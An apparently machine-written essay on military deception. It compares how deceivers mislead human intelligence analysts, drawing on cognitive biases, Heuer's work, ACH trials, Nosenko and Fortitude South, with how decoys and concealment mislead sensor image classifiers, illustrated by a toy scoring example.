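# Deceiving Human Analysts and Deceiving Machine Classifiers

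## What a deceiver tries to change, in a person and in a machine

Military deception means deliberately misleading an enemy so that the enemy acts, or fails to act, in a way that helps the deceiver. It is as old as written accounts of war, which describe feigned retreats, false campfires, dummy fortifications and forged letters. For most of that history the victim was a person, such as a sentry, an intelligence analyst or a general. In recent decades armies have given some of the work of observation to computer programs. Many of these are classifiers, which assign an image, a radar return or a sound one of a fixed set of labels, such as "tank" or "truck", and a score. A deceiver who faces such an army may have to mislead the program, the people who use its output, or both.

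Scholars and armies define deception in slightly different ways, and the differences matter once machines are involved. Daniel, Herbig and colleagues (1980), in *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception*, a study for the U.S. Central Intelligence Agency, call it "the deliberate misrepresentation of reality done to gain a competitive advantage". On their account, the deceiver tries to shape what the target believes in order to influence what the target does and benefit from it. A lie must be believed to deceive anyone, and people often call a deception successful at that point, but Daniel, Herbig and colleagues measure success by the benefit to the deceiver.

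The U.S. Army's field manual *Army Support to Military Deception* (2019) treats the target as an enemy decision maker, and the plan must lead that person to a particular action or inaction. Enemy sensors are normally only "conduits" that carry information to the target. Monroe's thesis *Deception* (U.S. Naval Postgraduate School, 2012) also requires the target to act. Monroe objects that Daniel and Herbig tie deception too closely to falsehood, since a deceiver can mislead with true events, such as a real exercise. The objection has some force, though Daniel and Herbig put withholding information at the core of their concept.

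All of these definitions assume that the target of deception is a mind. In *The Future of Deception in War*, a report on lessons from Ukraine, Ryan and Singer (2025) allow that deception may target the human mind, the machines people rely on, or both. What it could mean to deceive a machine depends on which part of the work the machine does.

### From sensor to decision

Suppose that a drone with a thermal camera crosses a line of trees at dusk and records a warm, box-shaped patch. Self, Miller and Dixon (2005), in *Acquisition Level Definitions and Observables for Human Targets*, written for the U.S. Army's night-vision laboratory, divide what follows into stages. Detection comes when an observer decides that the patch may be of military interest and does something to look closer, such as changing the magnification or turning another sensor on it. Classification sorts the object into a broad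 class, such as tracked or wheeled vehicles. Recognition narrows the class to a category, such as tank or personnel carrier, and identification gives the model, such as T-80. (A classifier, despite its name, may do any of these jobs, depending on the labels that its makers chose.)

Detection establishes very little. Self and colleagues note that a number of false alarms usually come before a real one, and that a detected object may not matter. Even identification, the most detailed stage, may not establish which side a vehicle belongs to. The definitions of about 1992 included allegiance in identification, but under the 2005 revision no stage confirms it. The scheme fits people on foot even less well, because an observer has to tell a rifle from a rake and then combine several such details with knowledge of the situation to judge whether the person is a combatant.

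A commander who knows that the patch is a T-80 still needs to learn why it is there. Steinberg's *A Model for Situation and Threat Assessment* describes the remaining steps with a standard model of data fusion, the combining of reports from many sources. Analysis moves from signals to objects, then to situations, and then to their likely consequences. A situation consists largely of relationships, most of which sensors cannot record. For example, an analyst who finds a fire-control radar near some missile launchers infers that they form an air-defence battery. In threat assessment, the analyst then judges the enemy's capability, opportunity and intent. After that, the commander decides whether to fire, move or wait.

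Steinberg allows for people, machines or both to make inferences at every level. In practice, classifiers mostly work at the early stages, identifying objects, while people still do most of the later work of judging what the enemy is about to do. One reason is that engineers can collect thousands of pictures of tanks, but surprise invasions are rare and no two are alike. Theodore Sarbin, a psychologist who contributed to the 1980 study, argued that strategic deceptions are unique events, which cannot be predicted from the statistics of many similar cases.

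A deceiver can mislead an observer about what an object is without misleading them about what its presence means, and the reverse. Before Germany attacked the Soviet Union in June 1941, it could not hide the troops massing on the border, so it explained them as an exercise linked to the invasion of Britain. Stalin also expected an ultimatum before any attack. A machine that labelled every German tank correctly would not have corrected him, because the falsehood concerned the tanks' purpose. A rubber tank misleads an observer about what the object is, and it leads to a wrong judgement about what the enemy is doing only if somebody counts it and draws a conclusion from the count. Classic deception theory deals mainly with such judgements, and treats dummies and camouflage as ways of influencing them.

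### Hiding the real and showing the false

Bell and Whaley (1991) give the best-known classification of deception methods in *Cheating and Deception*, drawing on military history, stage magic and animal behaviour. They argue that every deception hides something real or shows something false, and that hiding and showing each have three forms.

| Method | What the deceiver does | An example from Bell and Whaley |
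|---|---|---|
| Masking (hiding) | Blends the object into its background | A Soviet submarine sailed for Cuba directly beneath a merchant ship, whose noise covered its own |
| Repackaging (hiding) | Gives the object the appearance of something else | An armed ship poses as a small freighter |
| Dazzling (hiding) | Confuses the details of something that the enemy knows is there | In 1944 General Patton's planners sent movement orders to five "Third Armies", one of them real |
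| Mimicking (showing) | Copies one or more features of a real thing | A soldier raises a hat on a stick to draw fire |
| Inventing (showing) | Creates something new and false | Armies set up rubber tanks and fake airfields |
| Decoying (showing) | Offers a false alternative that draws attention away | A quarterback looks left and runs right |

Soldiers call a rubber tank a decoy, but Bell and Whaley classify it as inventing and reserve "decoying" for misdirection. Showing always hides something, even if only the fact that the rubber tank's field is otherwise empty, but hiding rarely requires showing anything.

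The hat on the stick shows that a deceiver needs to reproduce only the characteristics on which the observer relies. This is the idea in the scheme that matters most for machines. Ryan and Singer report that in December 2024, before an attack near the village of Lyptsi, Ukrainian drones dropped loudspeakers behind Russian lines to play recordings of Ukrainian voices. The voices stood in for soldiers, as the hat does. In sensor terms, the deceiver supplies or suppresses part of a signature, which is whatever an object gives off or reflects that a sensor can record, such as heat, outline, radar return or radio emission. A cue is a feature of the sensor's input that moves a judgement towards one answer.

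Monroe objects that Bell and Whaley's theory leaves out the psychology that lets a deception work. This is a real gap in an account of human victims, but it also makes the scheme easier to apply to other kinds of observer, since it describes changes to an object's appearance and covers little of what goes on inside the observer. *Cheating and Deception* opens its catalogue with animals for that reason. A chameleon does not think about its colour, and natural selection produced its disguise without anyone planning it.

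The scheme doesn't explain how the victim finds things out. *Using Deception to Hide Things from Hackers* describes three ways an adversary can discover something hidden: observing it directly, gathering evidence and forming hypotheses, or learning of it from others. The model comes from computer security but also applies elsewhere. Hiding works by disrupting some part of these processes. A thermal blanket over an engine blocks observation, while a plausible story about an exercise lets the adversary observe but leads them to a wrong hypothesis.

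### Doubt and false certainty

Deceptions aimed at an enemy's plans differ in the state of mind they are meant to produce. Daniel and colleagues distinguish ambiguity-increasing ("A-type") deception from misleading ("M-type") deception, which the U.S. Army's manual calls ambiguity-decreasing.

The first kind leaves the target unsure. Analysts usually assume that an enemy's preparations will reveal the plan as the day approaches, so the deceiver tries to keep enough false possibilities plausible that the plan never becomes fully clear. The target may then wait for better information, or spread forces thinly to cover every case. In Plan Bodyguard, which protected the Normandy landings of 1944, the Allies threatened invasions of Scandinavia, western and southern France, Italy and the eastern Mediterranean. Daniel and Herbig credit it with helping to keep German forces in Norway and the Balkans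 that Germany needed more in France. Plan Barclay, before the invasion of Sicily in 1943, created doubt about both place and time. The British simulated preparations for other landings and then staged two postponements of them.

The second kind removes doubt by making one wrong answer attractive. Daniel and Herbig's strongest case is the German plan against Stalin, which they quote Whaley as saying left him "quite certain, very decisive, and wrong". This kind of deception usually builds on something the target already believes, because reinforcing a belief is easier than changing one, which planners call Magruder's principle. The reward can be larger, because a victim who is sure concentrates everything in the wrong place. It is also harder to plan, because the planner has to know how the enemy's intelligence system and its commander work. The U.S. Army advises matching the method to the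 person, using ambiguity against indecisive, risk-averse commanders and false certainty against strong-minded ones who accept risk.

Few real deceptions only mislead or only confuse. Prudent commanders keep something in reserve for the alternative they think unlikely, so Daniel and Herbig treat the two kinds as ends of a scale. Fortitude South, the part of the Normandy cover plan that pointed to a landing at the Pas de Calais, was, by their estimate, about three-quarters of the way towards complete misdirection just before D-Day. Hitler and most of his generals expected the main attack at Calais, but they still posted troops from Belgium to Cherbourg. A plan to mislead can also end up only confusing the target if the target delays the choice the deceiver wants.

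### How a classifier turns an image into a label

Engineers build a classifier from labelled examples. They collect images, people mark each one ("tank", "truck", "no vehicle"), and a training program adjusts the classifier until its answers mostly agree with the marks. In the simplest kind, a list of numbers x₁ to xₙ describes the features of an image. The classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds the products and a constant b, and converts the sum z into a score between 0 and 1:

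z = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The weights start at arbitrary values. For each example, the training program measures how far the score is from the correct label and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many passes through the examples, the engineers stop changing the weights, and the classifier applies the same arithmetic to every new image. The neural networks that now label most images are trained on the same principle, but they have millions of weights arranged in layers, and training also determines which features they compute. Nobody writes down what a tank looks like, so the weights reflect whatever separated the tank pictures from the rest. This may include shortcuts, which are cues that happened to appear with tanks in the training set and that the designers never intended the classifier to use.

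The system reports a target when the classifier's score is above a threshold that somebody has set. A false alarm is a report where there is no target, and a miss is a target that goes unreported. In an invented example, 20 of 10,000 image patches contain a tank. At a low threshold, the classifier might find 18 of the tanks and raise a false alarm on 1 per cent of the other patches, or about 100 of them. A higher threshold might cut the false alarms to 10 but find only 12 tanks. The better choice depends on how serious a miss is and how many people are free to check the reports, so a person has to make it.

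The program is also limited to a fixed list of labels. If the designers included no label for dummies, it cannot return "dummy". It can give a rubber tank a high or low score for "tank", or a high score for another label.

### Deceiving a program that has no beliefs

A classifier's arithmetic contains no beliefs about the enemy, so a definition of deception based on the victim's beliefs does not apply to it as it stands. Biologists face a similar difficulty with animals, and *A framework for understanding post-detection deception in predator–prey interactions* (2023) defines deception as "the transmission of misleading or manipulative signals", with no mention of belief. Deceiving a classifier can similarly be defined as deliberately causing a wrong output by arranging what reaches the sensor. Fog may also make a classifier miss a tank, but that is not deception because nobody did it on purpose.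 Breaking into the computer or tampering with the training examples is a different kind of attack.

Consider a toy classifier with two features, where x₁ is 1 if a patch contains a hot engine, x₂ is 1 if it contains a long gun barrel, and each is otherwise 0. Training has produced weights of 3 and 2 and a constant of −2.5. An ordinary tank has both features, so z is 2.5 and the score is 0.92. If the crew covers the engine with a thermal blanket but leaves the barrel in view, z falls to −0.5 and the score to 0.38. If the crew also puts a heater inside a plywood box with no barrel, the box has a z of 0.5 and a score of 0.62. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier misses the tank and reports the box. No threshold fixes both errors, because the box scores higher than the tank. The crew caused the miss by hiding and the false alarm by showing. As with the hat on the stick, it changed only the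 few characteristics that carried weight.

The distinction between doubt and false certainty carries over less well to classifiers. A score of 0.52 resembles hesitation and a score of 0.99 resembles conviction, but a system that passes on only the label discards the difference. Postponing a decision or spreading forces to cover several possibilities is left to people, or to rules that people wrote, once they have the output. The deceiver's other two aims, the enemy's action and the profit from it, also depend on what happens after the output, such as whether a battery commander spends shells on the plywood box. The fewest steps come between label and action in a weapon that steers itself by a classifier's output, where a wrong label can waste the shot directly, without anyone on the victim's side having believed anything about that target.

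## How expectation shapes what an analyst concludes

An intelligence analyst usually has some view of the enemy before a report arrives, and this preconception affects how the analyst reads it. A classifier, by contrast, applies the same weights to every new image, regardless of how it labelled earlier ones. Much of the later research on how preconceptions help a deceiver builds on the work of Richards Heuer, a CIA operations officer who turned to studying how analysts reason. In *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* (1981), Heuer argued that ordinary habits of thought make a deception very hard to escape if it matches what the target expects. He drew his evidence mostly from laboratory psychology and warned that historians can seldom prove that a particular habit of thought caused a particular wartime mistake.

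### How an early view hardens

Heuer points out that evidence about an enemy's plans is nearly always ambiguous, and that the more ambiguous it is, the more people's expectations determine how they interpret it. Two analysts who agree that a photograph shows forty tanks near a border may still disagree about why the tanks are there, because each relies on what they already think about the enemy government.

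Analysts also first meet a problem when it is most confusing. Heuer cites a 1964 experiment by the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Mary Potter, in which people who had first seen a blurred picture had more trouble recognising it even after it became clearer. He infers that a specialist who has followed a crisis since the first vague rumours may understand it less well than a policymaker who first looks at it later, with better information. Decision makers also most want an interpretation within two or three days of an event, when there is little hard information, so the analyst has to fill the gaps with general ideas about how the country involved behaves.

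Later reports arrive a few at a time. No single one is strong enough to overturn the analyst's first view, so the analyst fits each into that view without weighing all of them together. American analysts described having worked this way before the 1973 Arab–Israeli war. The analyst has usually put the view in writing by the time later reports arrive, which gives the agency a reason to defend it as well.

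People adjust a starting estimate as information comes in, but usually not by enough, a tendency psychologists call anchoring. In one experiment, researchers showed people their own bias and urged them to overcome it on new questions, but it persisted. Heuer suggests that analysts might put earlier judgements aside and rethink a problem from scratch, though he says he knows of no experiment showing that people can do this.

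### Errors in weighing the evidence

People also place more confidence in a small body of reports that all agree than in a larger body with some contradictions. Two agents who tell the same story may persuade an analyst more than twenty agents of whom fifteen tell it and five contradict it. If the agents are independent and equally reliable, the twenty provide much stronger evidence, because supporting reports outnumber contradicting ones by ten rather than two. A few reports can be enough to persuade an analyst if nothing credible contradicts them, which is one reason deceivers try to control as many channels as they can. A channel is any route by which information reaches the target, such as an agent, a satellite image or intercepted radio traffic.

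An analyst who thinks a report has an 80% chance of being accurate should carry that doubt through the rest of the reasoning. In experiments, people tend instead to either reject the report and forget it or accept it and treat it as certain. The doubt they ignore can be large. If a conclusion depends on three independent reports, each 80% likely to be accurate, the chance that all three are right is only 51%.

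People are also slow to notice what is missing. In a study by Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues (1978), one group of experts received a diagram of all the ways a system might fail, and another received the same diagram with parts removed. The second group largely overlooked the gaps, which should have been easy to spot, and made worse judgments as a result. Heuer concludes that a deceiver runs less risk by leaving something out than by planting something wrong. An analyst looking for deception should ask what a real operation would produce, whether anyone could have observed it, and what it means if nobody did.

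Impressions can persist after the evidence for them has been discredited. In a 1975 experiment, participants tried to tell real suicide notes from invented ones and received scores unrelated to their answers. Even after the researchers explained that the scores were fictitious, people who had received high scores still thought they were good at the task, and those with low scores still thought they were bad at it. One explanation, which Heuer calls somewhat speculative, is that people who learn something immediately construct reasons why it should be so, and those reasons still seem plausible after the original fact has been discredited. A spy agency may therefore keep believing what a double agent told it even after discovering that the agent works for the other side.

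Sometimes an agency never accepts that its agent has been turned. During the Second World War, the British controlled a number of German agents and decided what they reported to Germany. The British tried to discredit one of these agents so that the others would look more trustworthy by comparison. They had him behave more and more blatantly like a traitor, but the Germans refused to believe that he was no longer loyal. Heuer, who takes the story from John Masterman's account of the operation, thinks it may be the most extreme of many such cases. Vanity may have played a part too, since a German officer who gave up the agent would also have been admitting his own failure. Heuer separates such biases of self-interest from the cognitive ones he is describing.

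He concludes from this that leaks and stray true reports do less harm to a deception than planners fear, because the victim will explain them away. He cites Barton Whaley's study of 68 cases of strategic surprise or deception between 1914 and 1968, in which no operation had perfect security. Deception succeeded in 91% of the cases in which somebody tried it, and 79% of the cases exploited the target's preconceptions. These figures are better evidence that deception usually works than that preconceptions are the reason. If both percentages refer to the same cases, more than half of the deceptions that did not exploit a preconception also succeeded, even if every failure was among them.

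### A worked example

A small calculation can separate the effect of a starting belief from the effect of bias. Suppose an enemy will attack at either A or B, and an analyst thinks A more likely, at odds of 4 to 1 (80%). Five independent reports arrive. Three are true and point to B, where the enemy intends to attack. The enemy planted the other two, which point to A. Each report has a strength of 2 to 1, meaning the analyst would be twice as likely to receive it if the attack were coming at the place it points to. The analyst doesn't know that any report is false.

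Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief, is simple when the belief takes the form of odds. The analyst multiplies the odds by 2 for each report that favours A and divides by 2 for each that favours B:

4 × 2 × 2 ÷ 2 ÷ 2 ÷ 2 = 2

The odds on A are now 2 to 1, or 67%. Suppose instead that the analyst gives full weight to the two reports that support A but counts each contradicting report as only 1.2 to 1. The odds on A are then 4 × 2 × 2 ÷ 1.2 ÷ 1.2 ÷ 1.2, about 9.3 to 1, or 90%. A second analyst starts with odds of 1 to 4 on A and receives the same reports. For this analyst, the planted reports are the ones that contradict the initial belief.

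| Starting odds on A | Every report at full weight | Contradicting reports at 1.2 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1 | 67% for A | 90% for A |
| 1 to 4 | 11% for A | 4% for A |

The two biased analysts end 86 percentage points apart. If both had updated correctly, they would still be 56 points apart because they began with different beliefs, so bias adds the other 30. Percentages understate the effect of bias because they compress differences near 0 and 100. In odds, the starting beliefs differ by a factor of 16 and bias widens the gap by a further factor of nearly 13, so the two matter about equally on that measure.

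How much the planted reports help the enemy also depends on the analyst's initial belief. With correct updating, they raise the first analyst's estimate for A from 33% to 67%, reversing the conclusion, but raise the second analyst's only from 3% to 11%. The odds quadruple in both cases, but only the first analyst was close enough to 50% for that to change the answer. Magruder's principle, that reinforcing a belief is easier than changing it, therefore holds to some extent even for a victim who reasons perfectly. Bias strengthens the effect. The biased believer in A would still put A at 70% without any planted reports, because the true reports have had so little effect. For the biased believer in B, the planted reports raise the estimate for A only from 3% to 4%.

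### Experiments on analysts

The figure of 1.2 is invented, but researchers have tested whether analysts discount contradicting reports. Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner (1989), in *Expert decision-making in evolving situations*, gave U.S. Army tactical intelligence analysts a realistic battlefield scenario. Working in pairs, the analysts chose the most likely of three routes for an enemy attack and stated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then received three batches of 15 reports. In each batch, three reports supported one of the two leading routes, three supported the other, and nine were neutral. A pair that weighed the reports evenly should have ended about as confident as it began.

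The analysts' confidence was high at the start and tended to rise, whichever route the pair had chosen. At the end, they rated how far each of the 45 reports supported or contradicted that route. They usually recognised contradicting reports as contradicting, but gave them less weight than supporting ones. They often called contradicting reports neutral, and sometimes called them deliberate enemy deceptions. This helps a deceiver, because an analyst who holds the false belief may dismiss a true report as planted.

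Confirmation bias is giving more weight to evidence that fits one's belief than to evidence against it. In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2004), Cheikes, Brown and colleagues tried to reproduce the Army result and find out where the bias enters. (A journal version followed in 2008, with Paul Lehner as first author.) Their 24 volunteers all worked for a large research corporation, and 12 had been intelligence analysts, typically for nine or ten years. The volunteers judged what had caused an explosion aboard the battleship USS *Iowa* in 1989: a crewman ramming the powder bags too hard, static electricity from friction, or a device planted by a sailor. They read 60 items of evidence in four rounds and, after each round, divided 100 points among the three explanations. The researchers ordered the evidence so that the early rounds favoured the ramming and the planted device, and only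 the later rounds made friction the strongest explanation.

The volunteers reversed the direction of the evidence in only 14 of 984 ratings. Their bias was in how much weight they gave it. The more points someone had given an explanation, the more strongly they rated the next round's evidence as favouring it. The correlation was 0.39, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. On a slightly different measure, the bias was weaker among the former analysts (0.23) than among the others (0.47). The biased analysts in the worked example make the same kind of error, although neither experiment measures it in odds.

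The evidence for anchoring was weaker. Volunteers who used no special method gave friction 30 points after the first round and 29 after the last, even though by then the researchers' own ratings made it the best-supported explanation. But the volunteers often disagreed with those ratings, and their scores varied so much that Cheikes and colleagues could draw no firm conclusion.

Most of these studies were small, and most participants in experiments on judgement are not analysts. In the meta-analysis *Predicting Serial Position Effects*, a chapter of a book on intelligence analysis, Martha Whitesmith pooled experiments on how the order of evidence affects belief. She found no compelling evidence that these effects, or confirmation bias, work differently in intelligence analysis than elsewhere. Task conditions probably do matter, including how much information there is, how much people must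 rely on memory, and whether they must answer for their conclusions.

### A remedy, and what tests of it found

Heuer's main advice in 1981 was to test several explanations against each other, because a report that supports an analyst's favourite explanation may fit the others equally well. He later turned this into a procedure called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which he taught in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). The book collects his articles on psychological research for working analysts. ACH has since entered official guidance in the United States and Britain.

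An analyst using Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) first lists every reasonable hypothesis and all the relevant evidence. The analyst then draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence, and marks whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis. The analyst sets aside items that fit every hypothesis equally well, because they don't help distinguish between hypotheses. The most likely hypothesis is the one with the least evidence against it, regardless of how much evidence supports it. Finally, the analyst checks how much the conclusion depends on a few items that might be wrong, and lists future events that would confirm or overturn it.

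The five reports in the worked example would produce this table, if the analyst also includes the possibility of deception:

| Evidence | Attack at A | Attack at B | Attack at B, with planted reports of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three reports pointing to B | Inconsistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Two reports pointing to A | Consistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| Items against the hypothesis | 3 | 2 | 0 |

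Between the first two columns, the count favours B whatever the analyst believed beforehand. This would correct an analyst who wrongly expected A, but the method also leaves out starting beliefs that rest on good grounds. If the enemy planted four reports instead of two, the count would favour A, even for an analyst who had sound reasons to expect B. The deception hypothesis in the third column can explain away any report that would otherwise contradict it, so it almost automatically has the fewest inconsistencies.

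Cheikes and colleagues asked half of their volunteers to use Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). Among people without experience as analysts, the correlation between belief and later ratings was 0.19 with the method and 0.77 without it. Among former analysts, the method made no significant difference. The apparent benefit comes from comparing seven people with five. Timing may also explain part of it, since those using ACH rated each item as they read it and the others rated everything at the end.

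Fifteen years later, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, ran a larger trial with 50 trainee analysts at a British intelligence organisation, who had an average of 14 months' experience. They randomly assigned half to a half-day course in ACH. All 50 then judged which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to, using each tribe's share of the population and how common each of 12 characteristics was in each tribe. The most likely tribe was the Conda, with a probability of 46%.

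The trained analysts were better at sorting useful evidence from useless evidence, and many more of them checked how far their conclusions depended on their assumptions. But they weren't more accurate. Nine of the 25 chose the correct tribe, the Conda, against eight of the 24 untrained analysts who gave an answer. Only three of the trained analysts used the tribes' population shares, which are the starting odds in this problem, compared with 13 of the untrained. Only five of the trained analysts followed the instruction to count only contradicting evidence, while 19 weighed evidence on both sides. In many cases, the trained analysts' final answers also didn't match their own ACH tables.

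The trial also casts doubt on the idea that analysts typically look only for evidence that supports their view. Of the 20 untrained participants whose method was clear, 16 used evidence both for and against each tribe. But apart from the population figures, they had no reason to favour any tribe before they saw the evidence. In the Army and *Iowa* experiments, people formed a view first and met the contradictions later, which is what a deceiver hopes for. The tribe problem also contained no false evidence, because the scenario stated that the captive had taken a truth serum. The trial therefore measures how well ACH improves ordinary inference, but reveals little about resistance to planted reports. Dhami and colleagues reply that a method which fails on a tidy problem is unlikely to do better on a messy one. That is plausible but untested, and ACH might help more on a messy problem, where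 analysts have more chances to forget evidence that a table would preserve.

Whitesmith also tested ACH on an intelligence scenario and found that it reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which evidence arrived. She defends small experiments, pointing out that many well-known studies of these biases had fewer than 50 participants, which does not prove they lacked statistical power. But a small sample matters more when the result is "no difference", because the experiment may have missed a modest benefit. Together, the tests give no good evidence that ACH reliably protects experienced analysts, but they don't rule out that it helps beginners somewhat.

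Statistical treatment of the answers did better. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, adjusted each analyst's probabilities from the tribe experiment so that the four tribes added up to 100%, then averaged the figures across analysts. This reduced the average error by 61%. Averaging works best when people make different mistakes that partly cancel out. A deception that exploits a belief shared by the whole agency would push everyone's estimate in the same direction, and averaging would preserve the error.

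Teams face the same difficulty. In an experiment by Gregorio Convertino and colleagues (2008), which Dhami and colleagues describe, nine groups of three students used a shared version of ACH. All the groups showed bias, but it was stronger in those whose members began with similar beliefs. For large problems, where no single analyst has time to build the case that the enemy is lying, Heuer proposed giving that job to a counterdeception staff. He recognised that such a staff might become an elite, or a devil's advocate whom nobody takes seriously.

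The psychologist Theodore Sarbin proposed a different remedy. According to Daniel and colleagues, he wanted people with a gift for understanding others to judge whether the suspicious evidence forms a credible plot. This fits how people naturally make sense of events, but it relies on the preference for a coherent story that a skilled deceiver tries to satisfy. Cheikes and colleagues name the search for such a story as one possible cause of confirmation bias.

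### Seeing deception where there is none

Whaley's historical cases suggest that warning analysts to expect deception can lead them to reject genuine information. He found ten occasions on which one side obtained detailed plans for an enemy attack beforehand. The recipients accepted all five fabricated sets of plans and rejected four of the five genuine ones. The sample is tiny, but nine errors in ten is much worse than chance. In November 1977, when President Sadat of Egypt announced that he would visit Jerusalem, Israeli military intelligence similarly judged his genuine offer most likely to be a cover for an attack. Historians have less reason to study cases like this than successful deceptions, so such mistakes may be more common than the record suggests.

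Heuer traces excessive suspicion to the same kinds of mental habit as excessive trust. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they recall examples, and famous deceptions are easier to recall than the many operations in which the enemy attempted none. Deception is also a satisfying explanation because it makes confusing events look planned, when the real cause may be a misread order or a disagreement between two ministries.

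People also tend to blame other people's conduct on their character and their own on circumstances. Heuer noticed a version of this at the CIA, where specialists on the Soviet Union attributed Chinese behaviour to the nature of the Chinese but saw Soviet leaders as constrained by events, while specialists on China did the reverse. An analyst who believes the enemy is devious by nature will see deviousness in almost anything the enemy does.

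Suspecting deception makes every report less believable, so many analysts avoid the question. Those who do take it up may suspect the wrong reports. In the worked example, the analyst began at 4 to 1 for A. If a warning leads the analyst to discard all five reports, the estimate for A returns to 80%. If the analyst discards the three true reports because they clash with the belief in A, it rises to 94%. The estimate falls to 33% only if the analyst discards just the two planted reports, which seemed the most reasonable. This is why Heuer doubts that general alertness helps much. Magicians, for example, use their audience's alertness to direct where it looks.

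The case of Yuri Nosenko shows how long a suspicion can last. Nosenko, an officer of the KGB, the Soviet security service, defected to the United States in early 1964, less than three months after President Kennedy's assassination. He said he had seen the KGB's file on Lee Harvey Oswald and that the KGB had never recruited Oswald. Some CIA officers concluded that Moscow had sent Nosenko to deceive them. An earlier defector, Anatoliy Golitsyn, had told them to expect false defectors, and Nosenko's story contained errors and contradictions. The CIA confined him without charge for more than three years. In 1968, after an internal review, the CIA accepted him as genuine, though some of the officers involved never did.

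The officers who suspected a plot could fit any evidence to it. When Nosenko's information led to real Soviet spies, they could say the KGB had sacrificed those spies to make him credible, and a bigger sacrifice implied a bigger deception. When he knew less than they thought a man of his rank should know, they counted that against him too. The hypothesis had become, in Heuer's words, "almost immune to disconfirmation", like the one in the third column of the ACH table. To test it, they needed to ask which facts would be *less* likely if Nosenko were a plant. The exposure of a valuable agent is one, since the KGB would have had to accept a real loss, but anyone who treats every such loss as bait never counts it as evidence against a plot.

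A later internal CIA review cautions against judging these officers too easily, since nobody investigating afterwards can recover how events looked at the time. It names individuals because the agency did not act as a single body in its decisions about Nosenko. Heuer had also taken a position in the dispute, according to a CIA obituary, *Remembering Richards J Heuer*, and by 1975 he feared that it would prevent his promotion in operations. He considered retiring to study for a doctorate, but a neighbour at the agency suggested that he join its new group on methods of analysis instead.

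## How deceivers build a story on what the target already believes

A deceiver who knows what the enemy expects can write a false story to fit. In 1980, contractors for the CIA collected ten rules for deception in *Deception Maxims: Fact and Folklore*, drawing on military history, laboratory psychology and game theory. The U.S. Army later gave its own officers a list of ten deception maxims. Several of the rules concern the deception story, the false account of the deceiver's plans that the planted evidence should suggest to the enemy.

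### Rules for building the story

Magruder's principle is that reinforcing a belief is easier than changing it. It is named after John Magruder, a Confederate general in the American Civil War. In April 1862 he held a line near Yorktown, Virginia, against a Union army several times the size of his own, and he repeatedly marched the same units within sight of the enemy to make his force look larger. The Union commander, George McClellan, was already inclined to believe that the Confederates outnumbered him, and he began a siege that lasted a month.

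Barton Whaley found that deceivers exploited the victim's beliefs in 79% of the cases he counted. This gives the rule some support, but the figure doesn't measure whether exploiting those beliefs worked better than the alternative. The evidence for the other rules comes mostly from wartime experience, experiments, and a few well-documented episodes.

R. V. Jones, a physicist who ran scientific intelligence for the British Air Ministry during the Second World War, observed that a fake is easier to catch when an investigator can examine it by several means at once. The 1980 study turned this into a rule that American officers now call Jones's dilemma. Deception becomes harder as the target gains more channels of information, but each channel the deceiver controls makes the story more believable. Suppose each channel outside the deceiver's control has an independent 30% chance of exposing the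 lie. The lie then survives one such channel 70% of the time, three 34%, and five 17%. If the deceiver plants three reports that each double the odds on the false story, an analyst who takes them for independent will multiply those odds by eight. An analyst who discovers that one officer wrote all three should count them as one report, which only doubles the odds.

Repeated false alarms can lead people to ignore a warning. In February 1942, Germany wanted to bring three large warships home from Brest through the English Channel, past British radar. According to the usual account, German signals staff had spent January jamming the radar for a few minutes each dawn, a little longer every day, so that the operators came to blame the interference on the weather. The ships were well up the Channel before the British understood what was happening.

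Tired operators are only part of the explanation, because even an analyst who reasons perfectly would pay less attention to a warning sign that has become common. Suppose an army always gathers at the border in the week before it attacks, and otherwise gathers there one week in fifty. A gathering is then 50 times as likely in a week before an attack as in any other week. If the army starts gathering every second week, a gathering is only twice as likely before an attack, so it is much weaker evidence that one is coming.

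Under the sequencing rule, the deceiver arranges events so that the false belief lasts as long as possible. Anything that would reveal the real plan comes late, as do the riskiest parts of the false plan, so that an enemy who sees through the deception has little time to react. The rule suits a victim whose early view becomes hard to change, as analysts' views tend to.

The study also stresses feedback, meaning news of what the target now believes. An enemy who does nothing may have believed the story or may never have received it, and a planner without feedback cannot tell which. The political scientist Robert Axelrod made a related mathematical argument that a side should sometimes save a means of deception for a high-stakes occasion, even at the risk of losing it unused. The British treated their double agents this way, and used much of the credibility they had built up for deception in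 the summer of 1944.

### Fortitude South, 1944

German commanders had good reasons to expect the Allied invasion of France at the Pas de Calais. The Channel is narrowest there, fighter aircraft from England could stay overhead longest, and the route to Germany's industrial region was short. Germany had stationed the Fifteenth Army, its strongest force on the French coast, there. But the commanders were never fully convinced, and in the spring of 1944 Hitler also began to worry about Normandy and sent some reinforcements there.

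In Fortitude South, the Allies therefore had to keep alive the Germans' existing fear of an attack on Calais, above all after troops had landed somewhere else. To do this, they created a mostly fictitious First U.S. Army Group in south-east England and put General Patton in command of it. The story was that any landing in Normandy would be a feint to draw German troops south, and that Patton's army would then cross to Calais.

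The Allies fed this story to several channels at once, and the channels seem to have differed greatly in effect.

| Channel | What the Allies put on it | Sign that it reached the Germans |
|---|---|---|
| Double agents | Sightings of troops, badges and vehicle markings | German commanders cited the reports, and the Allies read German messages that relied on them |
| Radio | Traffic imitating an army in Kent | Little clear evidence of a separate effect |
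| Dummy landing craft | Scores of canvas-and-pipe boats in East Anglian harbours and rivers | German aircraft had few chances to photograph them |
| General Patton | Publicity about a commander whom the Allies thought the Germans feared | German records show no interest in his displayed travels of late 1943 |

The agents' reports mixed truth with invention. According to *Operation Quicksilver (WWII)*, an encyclopedia article on this part of the plan, agents described the real forces in south-central England largely accurately. They reported few troops in the south-west, where many were waiting, and placed mostly fictitious units in the south-east. German analysts could piece together the false army themselves from small details. The most important agent was Juan Pujol García, a Spaniard whom the British called Garbo, who invented 27 sub-agents and collected German money for them.

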